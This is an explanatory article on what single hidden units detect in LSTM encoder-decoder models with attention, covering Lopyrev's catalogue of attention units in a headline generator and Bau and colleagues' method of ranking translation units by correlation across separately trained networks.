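# What single hidden units detect in LSTM encoder-decoder models with attention

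## LSTM encoder-decoders, attention and what a hidden unit is

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a neural network that processes a sequence one element at a time and keeps information about earlier elements in two vectors, or lists of numbers. An encoder-decoder model joins two such networks. The encoder processes an input sequence, such as an English sentence, and the decoder generates an output sequence, such as its Spanish translation. This was the usual design for neural machine translation for a few years after 2014, and researchers also used it to generate headlines and inflect words.

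A hidden unit is one number in the vector that the network computes at each step. Nobody gives it a meaning in advance. Training adjusts the network's weights (the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs) until the outputs match the examples, and what each unit responds to is a by-product. Between 2015 and 2021, several groups reported single units in these models that respond to subjects and objects, the ends of noun phrases, names, negation or tense. Whether the models use this information is harder to establish, and depends on where the unit is in the network and what it feeds into.

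### Reading and writing one word at a time

*Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (2014) set out the basic encoder-decoder design. The encoder and decoder are both recurrent networks, so each one's state depends on its state at the previous step. The encoder reads the input one symbol at a time, updating its state vector after each. The final vector summarizes the whole input, and the decoder generates the output from it.

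In *RNNs and LSTMs*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) use the example of translating "the green witch arrived" into Spanish. Each word first becomes a vector, called an embedding, which the encoder combines with its previous state. A separator symbol follows "arrived", and the decoder then starts generating the translation. It computes a score for every word in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax, a function that makes them all positive and scales them to sum to 1. If "llegó" has the highest probability, the decoder outputs it and takes it as its next input. "La", "bruja" and "verde" follow, then an end symbol. The verb comes first in the Spanish sentence but last in the English one, so substituting word by word would not work.

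The training data are pairs of input and output sequences, with no labels marking subjects or noun phrases. The loss at each output position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct word.

### Inside the LSTM

The two vectors that an LSTM carries along are the cell state *c*, its internal memory, and the hidden state *h*, which it passes on to other parts of the network. Each has one entry per hidden unit. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, give the standard update. With x_t for the input vector at step t:

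```
f_t = σ(W_f (h_{t-1}, x_t) + b_f)       forget gate
i_t = σ(W_i (h_{t-1}, x_t) + b_i)       input gate
o_t = σ(W_o (h_{t-1}, x_t) + b_o)       output gate
g_t = tanh(W_g (h_{t-1}, x_t) + b_g)    new content

c_t = f_t * c_{t-1} + i_t * g_t
h_t = o_t * tanh(c_t)
```

Training sets the matrices W and the vectors b. The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, tanh maps it into the range from −1 to 1, and the asterisk means element-by-element multiplication of two vectors. The first four lines mix all the units, since every gate depends on the whole previous hidden state. The last two lines keep the units separate, since each unit has its own memory slot and its own three gates.

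Suppose a unit's cell value is 2.0, its forget gate is 0.9, its input gate is 0.5, and the new content is −0.4. The new cell value is 0.9 × 2.0 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = 1.6. If the output gate is 0.3, the unit's hidden state is 0.3 × tanh(1.6), or about 0.28.

Because the output gate lies between 0 and 1 and the tanh between −1 and 1, every entry of the hidden state lies between −1 and 1. An activation of 0.9 is therefore close to the maximum in any LSTM. The cell state, as McCoy and colleagues point out, has no such bound, because each step can add almost 1 to it. It therefore matters which vector a researcher inspects. Cell values of 3 and 6 differ greatly, but their tanh values are 0.995 and 0.99999, so they look the same in the hidden state. An output gate near 0 can also hide a large cell value altogether.

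### Attention as a sum over units

In the basic scheme, all the decoder's information about the input has to pass through one vector. Reversing the word order of the source sentence showed how much this limited the network. *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (2014) reported that the reversal raised translation quality from 25.9 to 30.6 BLEU. (BLEU measures, from 0 to 100, how closely output text matches a human reference, based on the share of its short word sequences that also occur in the reference, with a penalty for output that is too short.) Reversal puts the first words of the source next to the first words of the translation, which makes the connection between them easier to learn.

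Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, removed the bottleneck instead. Their decoder uses a weighted sum of the encoder's hidden states at all positions and computes new weights for each output word, a method called attention. On English-to-French translation, with both models trained on sentences of up to 50 words, attention raised BLEU from 17.82 to 26.75. The decoder can give weight to several words at once. When "the man" is translated as "l'homme", the choice between "le", "la", "les" and "l'" depends on the noun, and the trained decoder gave weight to both English words when it produced "l'".

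The version that matters most for single units is the dot-product form, one of several that Luong, Pham and Manning (2015), in *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*, compared. For each input position s it takes three steps:

```
score(s)  = sum over units k of  h_dec,k × h_enc,k(s)
weight(s) = exp(score(s)) / sum over all positions s' of exp(score(s'))
context   = sum over positions s of  weight(s) × h_enc(s)
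```

To compute the score, the model multiplies the decoder's current hidden state by the encoder's hidden state at position s, unit by unit, and adds up the products. The second line is a softmax again, so the attention weights sum to 1. The context vector is the average of the encoder's hidden states, weighted by attention. Luong and colleagues joined the context vector to the decoder's hidden state, passed the two through one more layer and predicted the next word from the result.

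The score has one term per hidden unit, and so one can write down exactly what a single unit contributed. Here is a toy model with three units and two input words:

| Unit | Decoder | Encoder at "witch" | Encoder at "arrived" | Term for "witch" | Term for "arrived" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.7 | 0.72 | −0.63 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
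| Score | | | | 1.05 | −0.69 |

The softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.85 for "witch" and 0.15 for "arrived". Without unit 1, the scores would be 0.33 and −0.06 and the weights 0.60 and 0.40, so most of the preference for "witch" comes from unit 1. Unit 2 is negative at "witch" but still raises the word's weight, because the decoder's value for that unit is also negative. Whether an encoder unit raises or lowers a word's score therefore depends on the sign of the corresponding decoder unit as well as its own.

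The bound on activations also limits how much one unit can do. Since the softmax exponentiates the sum, each unit multiplies the ratio between two positions' weights by some factor, and with all values between −1 and 1 that factor cannot exceed e², about 7.4. The models of Luong and colleagues had 1,000 units per layer, so there is plenty of room for many small contributions to outvote a large one. (Rotating both vectors together would leave every score as it was and change all the terms.)

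Only some kinds of attention have a score that splits into one term per unit. Bahdanau and colleagues computed the score with a small neural network that mixes the units before applying a tanh, so no term belongs to a single unit. Even in dot-product attention, an encoder unit is used to compute both the attention weights and the context vector. Lopyrev (2015), in *Generating News Headlines with Recurrent Neural Networks*, noted this dual use and built a simplified attention mechanism that separates the two.

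### Encoders that read in both directions

In an encoder that reads from left to right, a unit's activation at each word can depend only on that word and the ones before it. At "green" in "the green witch arrived", no unit can depend on "witch". Bahdanau and colleagues therefore used a bidirectional encoder, in which one recurrent network reads the sentence forwards and another reads it backwards. The model joins their hidden states at each word into one vector. Their encoder had 1,000 forward and 1,000 backward units per word.

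In a one-layer bidirectional encoder, a forward unit can respond only to the current word and those before it, and a backward unit only to the current word and those after it, which limits how each can be interpreted. For example, if only the next word shows that a phrase has ended, a forward unit that seems to mark the phrase's last word is at best predicting the ending. The constraint weakens in encoders with several stacked layers if the upper layers take the joined forward and backward vectors as input.

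### What "this unit detects X" can mean

Researchers use "detects", "encodes" and "represents" for claims of quite different strength.

The most modest claim about a unit is that it is active when X is present. Researchers support this claim by colouring a text according to the unit's activation, or by sorting a corpus by activation and studying the top of the list. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) describes a study in which researchers took the 20 five-word contexts that activated each unit most and named the common theme by hand. The method takes little effort and can reveal things that nobody had thought to look for, but it is subjective and works poorly for units that play several roles. *On the Linguistic Representational Power of Neural Machine Translation Models* (Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues, 2019) called such visualisations "somewhat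 anecdotal". A list of top activations also omits cases where X occurs and the unit stays near zero.

Those misses matter if the claim is that one can predict X from the unit. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier. Belinkov and colleagues trained a translation model, ran it over text to collect its activations, and trained a classifier to recover linguistic labels from them. For a single unit, the classifier may be just a threshold. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), which deals with image networks, gives a common working definition, under which a neuron represents a concept if its activation can classify that concept. If X is a label, the usual measure is F1, which runs from 0 to 1. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the classifier's positive predictions that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases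 that it finds). If X is a quantity, such as a word's position in the sentence, the measure is R-squared, the share of the variation in X that the prediction accounts for. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

Probes can also mislead. A powerful probe may learn the labelling task by itself, relying little on what the network has learned, so careful researchers also run it on untrained networks or on made-up labels. Even a perfect score would not show whether the decoder uses the unit.

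The strongest claim about a unit said to detect some feature X is that changing the unit changes how the network handles X. Testing this requires setting the unit to zero (ablation) or to some other value and checking whether, for example, the negation disappears from the translation or the past tense becomes the present. The effect has to be specific to X, because a general drop in BLEU shows only that the unit does something. Finding no effect also proves little, since other units may carry the same information. Ruling that out would require ablating combinations of units, and Sajjad and colleagues note that trying all of them is computationally infeasible.

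Philosophers and neuroscientists draw much the same division. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish internal states that carry information, states that hold it in a usable form, and states that the system in fact uses. The signal leaving the retina, for instance, contains the identity of the object in view, but a simple linear decoder cannot extract it. While a rat looks for food in a maze, its brain may hold easily decodable details of the wall's texture that play no part in finding the food. Baker and colleagues do not rank these categories; each suits a different research question. Explaining why a network produced a certain output requires knowing which states it used.

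Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, also requires that a component representing a property be able to misrepresent it. Suppose a language model rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room", and someone explains the error by saying that the model represented "waltzes" as a verb. If the explanation is right, correcting only that information inside the model should improve its judgement of the sentence.

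### Quotes, brackets and the start of the search

Researchers had studied the hidden activations of small recurrent networks since the early 1990s. *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (2015) led people to look for single units in LSTMs trained on real text. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei trained networks to predict the next character, some on Tolstoy's *War and Peace* (about 3.3 million characters) and others on the Linux kernel source code (about 6.2 million). These networks had no encoder, decoder or attention. They then coloured text by the tanh of single entries of the cell state.

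One unit started high at the beginning of each line and fell with every character until the next line break, tracking line length. Others switched on inside quotation marks, inside comments, or inside the brackets after an "if", and one grew stronger the more deeply a block of code was indented. The quotation unit stayed on through a passage of about 230 characters. This was surprising because training passed the error signal back over only 100 characters, so it could not directly reward a longer memory. Karpathy and colleagues thought the unit had developed on shorter quotations and then generalized to longer ones. To their knowledge, no one had shown such units on real data before. Their evidence is of the first kind, activity in the presence of X. They did not switch off the quotation unit to see whether the network would fail to close quotes.

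Transformers, networks built around attention without recurrence, have since displaced LSTMs in most language work. The August 2026 edition of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) covers Transformers in its core volume, and recurrent networks and LSTMs in chapter 14, after machine translation. The meaning of "neuron" has also changed. In *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), it means one unit in a Transformer's MLP block, the part of each layer that processes every position separately. The paper still traces its question, which neurons respond to a given concept, back to Karpathy and colleagues. Later studies often found one neuron responding strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recounts.

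## Twenty attention units in a headline generator

Karpathy and colleagues found their quotation and bracket units in networks without attention. In the same year, Lopyrev, at Stanford, searched for similar units in an encoder-decoder model that generated headlines for news articles. He focused on the units that determine the model's attention weights. Each of these units adds one term to the attention score of every input word, so its response to a word affects how much the decoder draws on that word.

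### The model and its headlines

The training data came from English Gigaword, a collection of several years of articles from six news agencies, including the New York Times and the Associated Press. Lopyrev used the first paragraph of each article as the input and the headline as the target output. He lowercased the text, replaced all but the 40,000 most frequent words with a placeholder, and dropped articles whose first paragraph had more than 50 tokens (words and punctuation marks) or whose headline had more than 25. This left 5.5 million articles with 236 million words. He tested on the last month of the collection and left out the month before it entirely, so that near-copies of training articles would not appear in the test data.

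The encoder and the decoder had four stacked LSTM layers of 600 units each. The encoder read only from left to right. The attention mechanism was the dot-product form of Luong and colleagues and used the hidden states of the top layer. During training, the decoder usually received the correct previous word of the headline as its next input. One time in ten it received a word the model had generated, because in use it would have to continue from its own output, including its mistakes. Training one model took four and a half days on a single graphics card.

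Lopyrev printed seven headlines that the model generated for randomly chosen test articles. For an article reporting that at least 72 people had died when a truck full of pilgrims plunged into a gorge in Rajasthan, the model produced "At least 72 dead in Indian road accident", although neither "road" nor "accident" occurs in the paragraph. It did worse on an article in which the UN refugee agency said that new Syrian visa rules had closed one of the last escape routes for Iraqis. In its headline, "U.N. refugee agency closes last routes to Iraq", the agency closes the routes instead of reporting the closure. For a football article, the model produced "United set for test test".

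The quality of the headlines also depended on the style of the article. The network generated quite good headlines for BBC, Wall Street Journal and Guardian articles, but poor ones, such as "The on the air", for almost every Forbes article that Lopyrev tried. His findings about the units therefore concern a network trained on the opening paragraphs of agency reports, which are full of names, casualty figures and days of the week.

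### Words read off a hidden state

Before he looked at single units, Lopyrev examined whole hidden states. In his model the context vector and the decoder's hidden state go straight into the final layer, which computes a score for every word in the vocabulary:

```
word scores = W_co × context + W_ho × h_dec + b
```

If the decoder gave all its attention to one input position, the context vector would simply be the encoder's hidden state at that position. One can therefore multiply W_co by a single encoder state, add b, and list the words with the highest scores. These are the words that the state would favour if the decoder attended to it. (The model of Luong and colleagues has an extra layer with a tanh at this point, so the contributions do not separate so neatly.)

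The article about the pilgrims begins "At least 72 people died and scores more were hurt". The ten highest-scoring words for the hidden state at "and" were "72", "at", "death", "in", "died", "dead", "to", the end symbol, "toll" and "people". Most of them come from the sentence so far or are related to it. The list for the state at "died", one word earlier, was "72", "at", "to", "in", the end symbol, the placeholder for rare words, "for", "as", a comma and "more". "Died", "death" and "dead" are missing from this list and appear only once the encoder has read "and".

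Lopyrev concluded that the network sometimes takes several steps to encode a word. The LSTM's design allows this because the information may already be in the cell state while the output gates keep it out of the hidden state. He did not count how often the delay occurs, but even an occasional delay makes single units harder to interpret, because an activation at one word may reflect the previous word or the whole phrase so far. Someone who saw a unit become active at "and" in this sentence might call it a conjunction unit when it actually encoded "died".

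He also applied the method to the decoder, using W_ho. At the first step of the same headline, the decoder's state favoured words and symbols that often open an agency headline, such as "urgent", an opening bracket, "at", "one" and "two". After the model generated "at", the top word was "least". The number 72, which came first on both lists from the encoder, is on neither list from the decoder. So in this example the decoder could have produced "at least" largely by itself, but the number had to come through attention.

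### A hypothesis that failed

Lopyrev's first idea was that the decoder holds a rough version of the next word and uses attention to look up the exact one. If the next word in the headline should be a number, the decoder's hidden state would resemble the encoder's hidden states at numbers in general. Their dot product would be highest where the text contains a number, and the context vector would supply its exact value.

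If this were right, a unit would have to mean the same thing in the encoder and the decoder. Multiplying the decoder's state by W_co, the matrix meant for the encoder's states, would then make sense. Just before the model generated a number, for instance, the resulting list should contain numbers. He tried this and found nothing meaningful in the lists.

That result counts against the idea that the decoder's state as a whole is a rough copy of an encoder state, but the two could still match on a few units. All 600 units affect the list of words, so a match on only a few could leave the top words unchanged. Lopyrev's next finding points in this direction. He examined which units contributed to the attention weights and found that a few played key roles, though he doesn't give their number or their share of the score.

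### Separate units for weights and content

This led him to separate the two uses that ordinary dot-product attention makes of every encoder unit. In Lopyrev's simplified attention, 50 of the 600 top-layer units determine the weights and the other 550 supply the content:

```
score(s) = sum over units k = 1 to 50 of  h_dec,k × h_enc,k(s)
context  = sum over positions s of  weight(s) × (units 51 to 600 of h_enc(s))
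```

He divided the decoder's top layer in the same way, with 50 units for the scores and 550 for predicting the next word. Any 50 units would have worked equally well, since the units have no roles before training.

The division only partly isolates the attention units, because they can still act through the gates to influence what the content units store at the next word. But an attention unit in the encoder now has only one direct route to the headline, which is through the attention weights. W_co no longer applies to the attention units, so the word lists can't be used to interpret them. They can only be interpreted from their activations or their effect on the attention weights.

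The change was meant to make attention easier to study, but the simplified model also performed better, with a lower loss and a higher BLEU score on held-out articles. Extra size cannot explain the improvement, because the final layer receives 50 fewer values from the context vector and 50 fewer from the decoder. This removes 100 weights for each of the 40,000 words, or about 4 million in total. Lopyrev suggests that separating the two computations reduces the noise in both.

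His evidence for the improvement is thin. He calculated the scores on only 384 articles, the size of one training batch, and reported no significance test. Koehn (2004), in *Statistical Significance Tests for Machine Translation Evaluation*, measured how reliable such comparisons are. He scored several translation systems on 30,000 sentences, treated these scores as their true quality, and then compared the systems on many smaller samples. With 300 sentences, or about 9,000 words, he could reliably identify the better system if its true lead was at least 2 to 3 BLEU points. With 100 sentences, a true lead of 2 points reached statistical significance in only 31% of the samples.

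Headlines are shorter than sentences. The seven reference headlines that Lopyrev prints average about ten words, so 384 of them would contain roughly 4,000 words, closer in size to Koehn's 100-sentence samples than to his 300-sentence ones. The comparison is only approximate because the thresholds depend on how similar the systems are.

Two studies from 2017 tested the same idea on other tasks. One of them, *Frustratingly Short Attention Spans in Neural Language Modeling* (Daniluk, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2017), argued that language models with attention use a single output vector for too many purposes: predicting the next word, helping determine the attention weights and storing content for later. Using one part of the vector for the weights and another for everything else lowered perplexity, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next word, from 82.0 to 78.2, and dividing it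 into three parts lowered perplexity to 75.8. All three models had about the same number of parameters, but the divided ones had larger hidden states, with 560 and 834 units against 296. A simpler model without attention, which joined parts of its three most recent output vectors, reached 75.9, so the gain may owe little to separating weights from content.

The evidence from translation is better. In *Key-value Attention Mechanism for Neural Machine Translation*, Mino, Utiyama and colleagues (2017) used half of the encoder's units for the weights and half for the content, which left the number of parameters almost unchanged. BLEU rose from 31.1 to 33.8 and from 29.6 to 30.7 on two English-to-Japanese test sets, and both gains were statistically significant. On a third set, with a much smaller vocabulary, it rose only from 49.1 to 49.3, which was not significant. A model that started with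 the same division but could learn to draw content from all the units scored 32.6, 30.0 and 49.6 on the three sets. These results make Lopyrev's improvement more believable, though they do not show that noise was the reason. Transformers also separate the two functions, using one vector per word (the key) to compute the weights and another (the value) for the content.

### The catalogue

Fifty attention units are a lot to interpret by hand, so Lopyrev's published catalogue describes a separate, smaller model with only 20. The table groups the catalogue's entries by kind, and many units appear more than once.

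| Kind | Units in the encoder | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects and objects | 9, 12, 18 (positive for objects, negative for subjects); 10; 20 | |
| Ends of phrases and fixed sequences | 3, 7, 17 | "probe" in "ethics probe"; "france" in "tour de france" |
| Names and places | 1, 14, 19 | |
| Numbers | 2, 11 | "$ 1,000" |
| Verbs of various forms | 4, 6, 7, 8, 11, 14, 19, 20 | "meet" in "will meet" |
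| Words that follow a certain kind of word | 2, 4, 8, 10, 11, 14 | "people" in "four people killed" |
| Function words, prepositions and negation | 6, 16 | "not" |
| Position in the text | 5 | the first of two sentences |
| Days of the week and adjectives | 15, 19 | |
| Most nouns and verbs | 13 | |

Units 9, 12 and 18 are all described as positive at the object of a verb and negative at its subject. Unit 10 responds to subjects and to the objects of some verbs, and unit 20 responds to subjects, objects and their verbs. Five of the twenty attention units therefore respond to subjects and objects.

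Lopyrev gives no example sentences for these five units, and word order might explain the pattern just as well. In most English news sentences the subject comes before the verb and the object after it, so a unit that was negative at nouns before the first verb and positive at nouns after it would look much the same. At "police" in "police arrest suspect", the encoder has not yet processed the verb, so a negative value there can only reflect how likely a noun at the start of a sentence is to be its subject. Passive sentences would help to distinguish these explanations. In "the suspect was arrested by police", a word-order unit would be negative at "suspect" and positive at "police", and a unit that responded to roles in the event would do the opposite.

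The same limitation applies to units 7 and 17, which Lopyrev labels as marking the end of a noun phrase. His example for unit 7 is "finance minister" in "former finance minister", where the phrase could have ended at either word. Such a unit would still be useful for attention, because "minister" is the first position where the hidden state can contain the whole phrase. A decoder that attends there can retrieve all of it at once. Unit 3, which responds to the last part of sequences such as "tour de france" and "al - qaida", may help in the same way, but its examples would also fit a unit that responds to any word that the preceding words make almost certain.

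The units for names and numbers come closest to fitting Lopyrev's original hypothesis, which failed. Unit 1 responds to the names of people and countries. Unit 2 responds to numbers with several parts and to nouns that follow a number or an adjective. Unit 11 responds to a number after a conjunction, such as "four" in "three people killed and four injured". If the decoder's value for unit 2 became positive whenever the headline needed a number, attention would go to the numbers in the text, as Lopyrev first imagined. He does not report what the decoder did with these units.

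Some units may help the decoder avoid certain words. Unit 15, for example, responds to days of the week. Six of the seven sample paragraphs mention a day, but none of the reference headlines do. A unit that identifies days would allow the decoder to lower the weights of those words.

Twelve of the 20 units have more than one entry. For a few of these, the entries are closely related. Unit 1 responds to names of people and names of countries, and unit 16 to function words and negations. "Not" is itself a function word, so the negation entry is weak evidence that unit 16 responds to negation in particular. Other researchers later reported a negation unit in a translation model. For most of the twelve, the entries are less closely related. Unit 8 responds to present participles and to noun phrases after "for", and unit 14 to verbs, locations and the word after "by". Later researchers called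 units with several unrelated responses polysemantic.

Some entries may look unrelated only because of the grammatical categories Lopyrev used. Units 4 and 11, for example, both respond to verbs after an auxiliary and to nouns after a preposition. In both constructions a content word follows a short function word, so the units may simply respond to the first content word after a function word. The catalogue is not enough to test this, because it does not record the cases in which a unit stayed inactive.

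This is the weakest of the kinds of evidence for detection described earlier. Lopyrev does not describe how he assigned the labels, and he gives no counts or accuracies. He calls the analysis "somewhat shallow", citing lack of time, and suspects that some units also respond to more complex things, such as types of sentence structure. All the entries come from one trained network, and another random seed might have produced a different set of units.

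Such labels may be too broad, and the common method of checking them only against the inputs that activate a unit most cannot reveal this. If an image unit responds only to dogs and cats, "pet" fits all its top images, but so does "animal". In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 measures of how well a description fits a unit. They made correct descriptions artificially too narrow and too broad and checked whether the score fell. Only five measures passed both tests, including correlation and F1.

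Unit 13's label, "Most nouns and verbs", needs such a test. In the paragraph about the pilgrims, 19 of the 35 words are nouns or verbs, so a unit that was active at random positions would fit the label more than half the time. *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) later catalogued translation units and included F1 scores for some of its labels, such as 0.59 for the unit that best found the beginnings of noun phrases.

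### What the decoder does with the units

An encoder unit affects the attention weights only when the decoder's value for the same unit is nonzero, because the model multiplies the two. Lopyrev tracked the decoder's values for two of the three subject/object units. Unit 12 starts positive in the decoder, which directs attention to the object, and later turns negative, which directs it to the subject. Unit 9 behaves almost like unit 12 in the encoder, but in the decoder it is usually 0 at first and becomes active only later in the headline.

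Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose the input is "police arrest suspect" and one subject/object unit has the encoder values −0.8, 0 and +0.8 at the three words. All other attention units contribute nothing. If the decoder's value is +0.9, the three scores are −0.72, 0 and +0.72. Their exponentials are 0.49, 1 and 2.05, which add up to 3.54, and dividing each by this sum gives the weights in the first row:

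| Decoder's value | "police" | "arrest" | "suspect" |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.9 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| −0.9 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| +0.9 in three identical units | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.89 |

When the decoder's value changes sign, the weights of "police" and "suspect" swap, although nothing in the encoder has changed. Unit 12 behaves this way. The row for a decoder value of 0 corresponds to unit 9 at the start of a headline. The encoder unit still distinguishes subject from object, and a probe could read the difference from it, but it has no effect on attention at that step. The model can therefore use the unit for some output words and not for others.

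The last row shows why three units with the same entry are not necessarily redundant. With one unit, the object receives only slightly more than half of the attention. If units 9, 12 and 18 all had these values, it would receive almost nine tenths. Because unit 9 becomes active only later, the network can also give one role slightly more attention at some steps and much more at others.

Six of the seven sample headlines begin with their subject, although Lopyrev's account of unit 12, in which attention goes to the object first, might lead one to expect the object. The seventh, "Urgent: Bin Laden alive, says Taliban chief", puts what the chief said before the chief. The other 19 units may outweigh unit 12 at the first step, or the decoder may need information about the object before it can choose a suitable subject and verb. The hidden state at the object also comes later in the sentence and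 may still contain the subject, just as the state at "and" contained "died". The smaller model with 20 attention units may also have written different headlines from the samples. Attention weights for a few complete headlines, alongside the values of unit 12, would have narrowed down these explanations.

The simplified attention would also have suited a more direct test. Setting the encoder's unit 12 to zero only when calculating the scores would leave the content of the context vector untouched, so any change in the headline would come from the attention weights. Reversing the sign of unit 12's value in the decoder should move attention from the object to the subject, and perhaps change the order of the headline. Lopyrev reports no such interventions. His observations of the decoder show that the sign of unit 12 changes during generation as one would expect from his description of the encoder,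 but they do not show how much the headlines depend on it.

### How far one unit can shift attention

The limit of e² (about 7.4) on how far one unit can change the ratio of two words' weights follows from the form of the softmax. Its denominator is the same for all input words, so it cancels when one divides the weight of word a by the weight of word b:

```
weight(a) / weight(b) = exp( score(a) − score(b) )
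                      = product over units k of
                        exp( h_dec,k × (h_enc,k(a) − h_enc,k(b)) )
```

Lopyrev used the LSTM variant that Zaremba, Sutskever and Vinyals describe in *Recurrent Neural Network Regularization* (2014), which keeps hidden values between −1 and 1. The difference between two encoder values is then less than 2 in size, and the decoder's value is less than 1 in size. Each unit's exponent is their product, so it lies between −2 and 2, which limits the effect of adding or removing one unit. In the example above, the exponent is 0.9 × 1.6 = 1.44, and the factor is about 4.2.

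Reversing a unit's sign can have a larger effect than removing it. In the example, "suspect" goes from 4.2 times the weight of "police" to 1/4.2 of it, a change by a factor of almost 18. A reversal can change this ratio by a factor of at most e⁴, or about 55.

The longest paragraph that the model accepted was 50 words. If one unit takes its highest possible value at a single word and its lowest at the other 49, while the other units contribute nothing, the weight of that word is at most 7.4 / (7.4 + 49), or 13%. Three such units could bring it to 89% and four to 98%. Real activations rarely reach these extremes at every position, so sharply focused attention needs more units than that. This is consistent with Lopyrev's observation that a few units played key roles, as long as "a few" means more than one or two.

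Lopyrev's training method may also have made it easier for a few units to dominate. Zaremba and colleagues had shown how to apply dropout to LSTMs. Dropout sets randomly chosen values to zero during training so that the network depends less on any of them. Lopyrev tried it, found no benefit and left it out of the models he analysed. Nothing in those models' training therefore penalized reliance on a handful of units, though he did not compare the units of models trained with and without dropout.

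In a Transformer, no tanh limits the values that enter the attention score, and single dimensions can become very large. In *Not All Dimensions Are Equal*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured each dimension's average absolute contribution to the score. Two dimensions stood out in one attention head of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model. They also tested four methods that replace the softmax with an approximation that takes less computation. Applying the approximation only to the roughly 5.5% of dimensions with the largest contributions produced 38% to 65% of the error from approximating all of them. With random numbers in place of the model's values, the share was 5% to 19%.

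However, a dimension can contribute a lot to the score and still have little influence on attention. If it has the same value at every input word, it raises or lowers all the scores equally, and the softmax cancels the effect. Sun and colleagues were looking for a more efficient form of attention and did not try to establish what their dominant dimensions respond to.

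## Translation units found by comparing separately trained models

Lopyrev catalogued the units of a single trained network. In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (ICLR 2019), Anthony Bau, Yonatan Belinkov and colleagues at MIT and the Qatar Computing Research Institute trained 18 networks separately and searched each one for units with close counterparts in the others. The idea came from research on image networks. If separately trained networks learn similar things, a unit that reappears across them probably matters for the task.

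The search needs no linguistic labels. Bau and colleagues used them only afterwards, to work out what the highest-ranked units respond to. Unlike Lopyrev, they also set units to zero or another chosen value and measured the effect on the translation.

### Eighteen encoders for the same English text

Fifteen of the networks translated from English, three each into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish. The other three learned to copy English sentences. All the text came from United Nations documents. The three networks for each output language each trained on a different set of 500,000 sentences from this corpus.

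The encoder and the decoder were two-layer LSTMs with 500 units, and the decoder used attention. A small network built each word's input vector from its letters, so the encoder had access to suffixes such as "-ed" and "-s". The analysis covered the top layer of the encoder.

Every encoder takes English as its input, so Bau and colleagues could run the same test sentences through all 18 encoders and compare the activations word by word. This allowed them to match a unit from an English-Arabic network with one from an English-Spanish network, even though the two decoders produce different languages.

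### Four rankings

Two of the four rankings use the Pearson correlation ρ between two units, which measures how closely their activations rise and fall together over a text, on a scale from −1 to 1.

```
ρ(x, y) = sum over words t of (x_t − mean of x) × (y_t − mean of y)
          / ( √(sum over t of (x_t − mean of x)²)
              × √(sum over t of (y_t − mean of y)²) )

MaxCorr(x) = the largest |ρ(x, y)| for any unit y in any other network

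MinCorr(x) = the smallest, over all other networks, of
             the largest |ρ(x, y)| for any unit y in that network
```

In this example with invented activations, unit A belongs to one network, B1 and B2 to a second, and C1 and C2 to a third.

| Unit | "recalls" | "efforts" | "the" | "published" | Correlation with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.0 | −0.6 | |
| B1 | −0.7 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.99 |
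| B2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| C1 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.59 |
| C2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.14 |

A's deviations from its mean are 0.7, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.7, and C1's are 0.4, −0.4, 0.3 and −0.3. The products of the paired deviations sum to 0.42. The square roots of the summed squares are 1.00 for A and 0.71 for C1, so the correlation is 0.42 / 0.71 = 0.59. A's best matches are B1 in the second network and C1 in the third, so its MaxCorr is 0.99 and its MinCorr is 0.59.

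B1 does almost the exact opposite of A but still counts as its best match because both scores ignore the sign. Ignoring it is sensible because the sign of an LSTM's hidden unit is arbitrary. Reversing it and adjusting the weights before and after the unit to match leaves the network's output unchanged.

A unit gets a high MaxCorr if it correlates strongly with a unit in at least one other network, but it gets a high MinCorr only if it does so in every other network. For the third ranking, Bau and colleagues used linear regression to predict a unit's activation from all 500 units of another network and ranked units by the size of the error. A unit can rank high by this method even if no single unit in the other network correlates strongly with it. The fourth method, singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), ranks directions, which are weighted combinations of units. It reduces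 each network's activations to the directions that account for 99% of their variance, then finds pairs of directions, one from each network, that correlate as strongly as possible.

A high MaxCorr suggests that a single unit carries the information. *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models* (2020), which used the same score to compare later language models, explains that if networks spread information over many units, individual units would match only if the networks happened to spread it similarly.

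The score lacks a baseline. Each unit has up to 8,500 candidates for its best match (500 in each of 17 networks), and some will correlate with it simply because both layers contain the same information somewhere. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) added a baseline in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, which applied the idea to Transformers trained from five random seeds. They correlated each neuron with random mixtures of a layer's neurons as well as with individual neurons, and subtracted the best mixture correlation from the best individual one. In one medium-sized model, the difference was above 0.5 for only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons. Across the models they tested, the share was between 1% and 5%.

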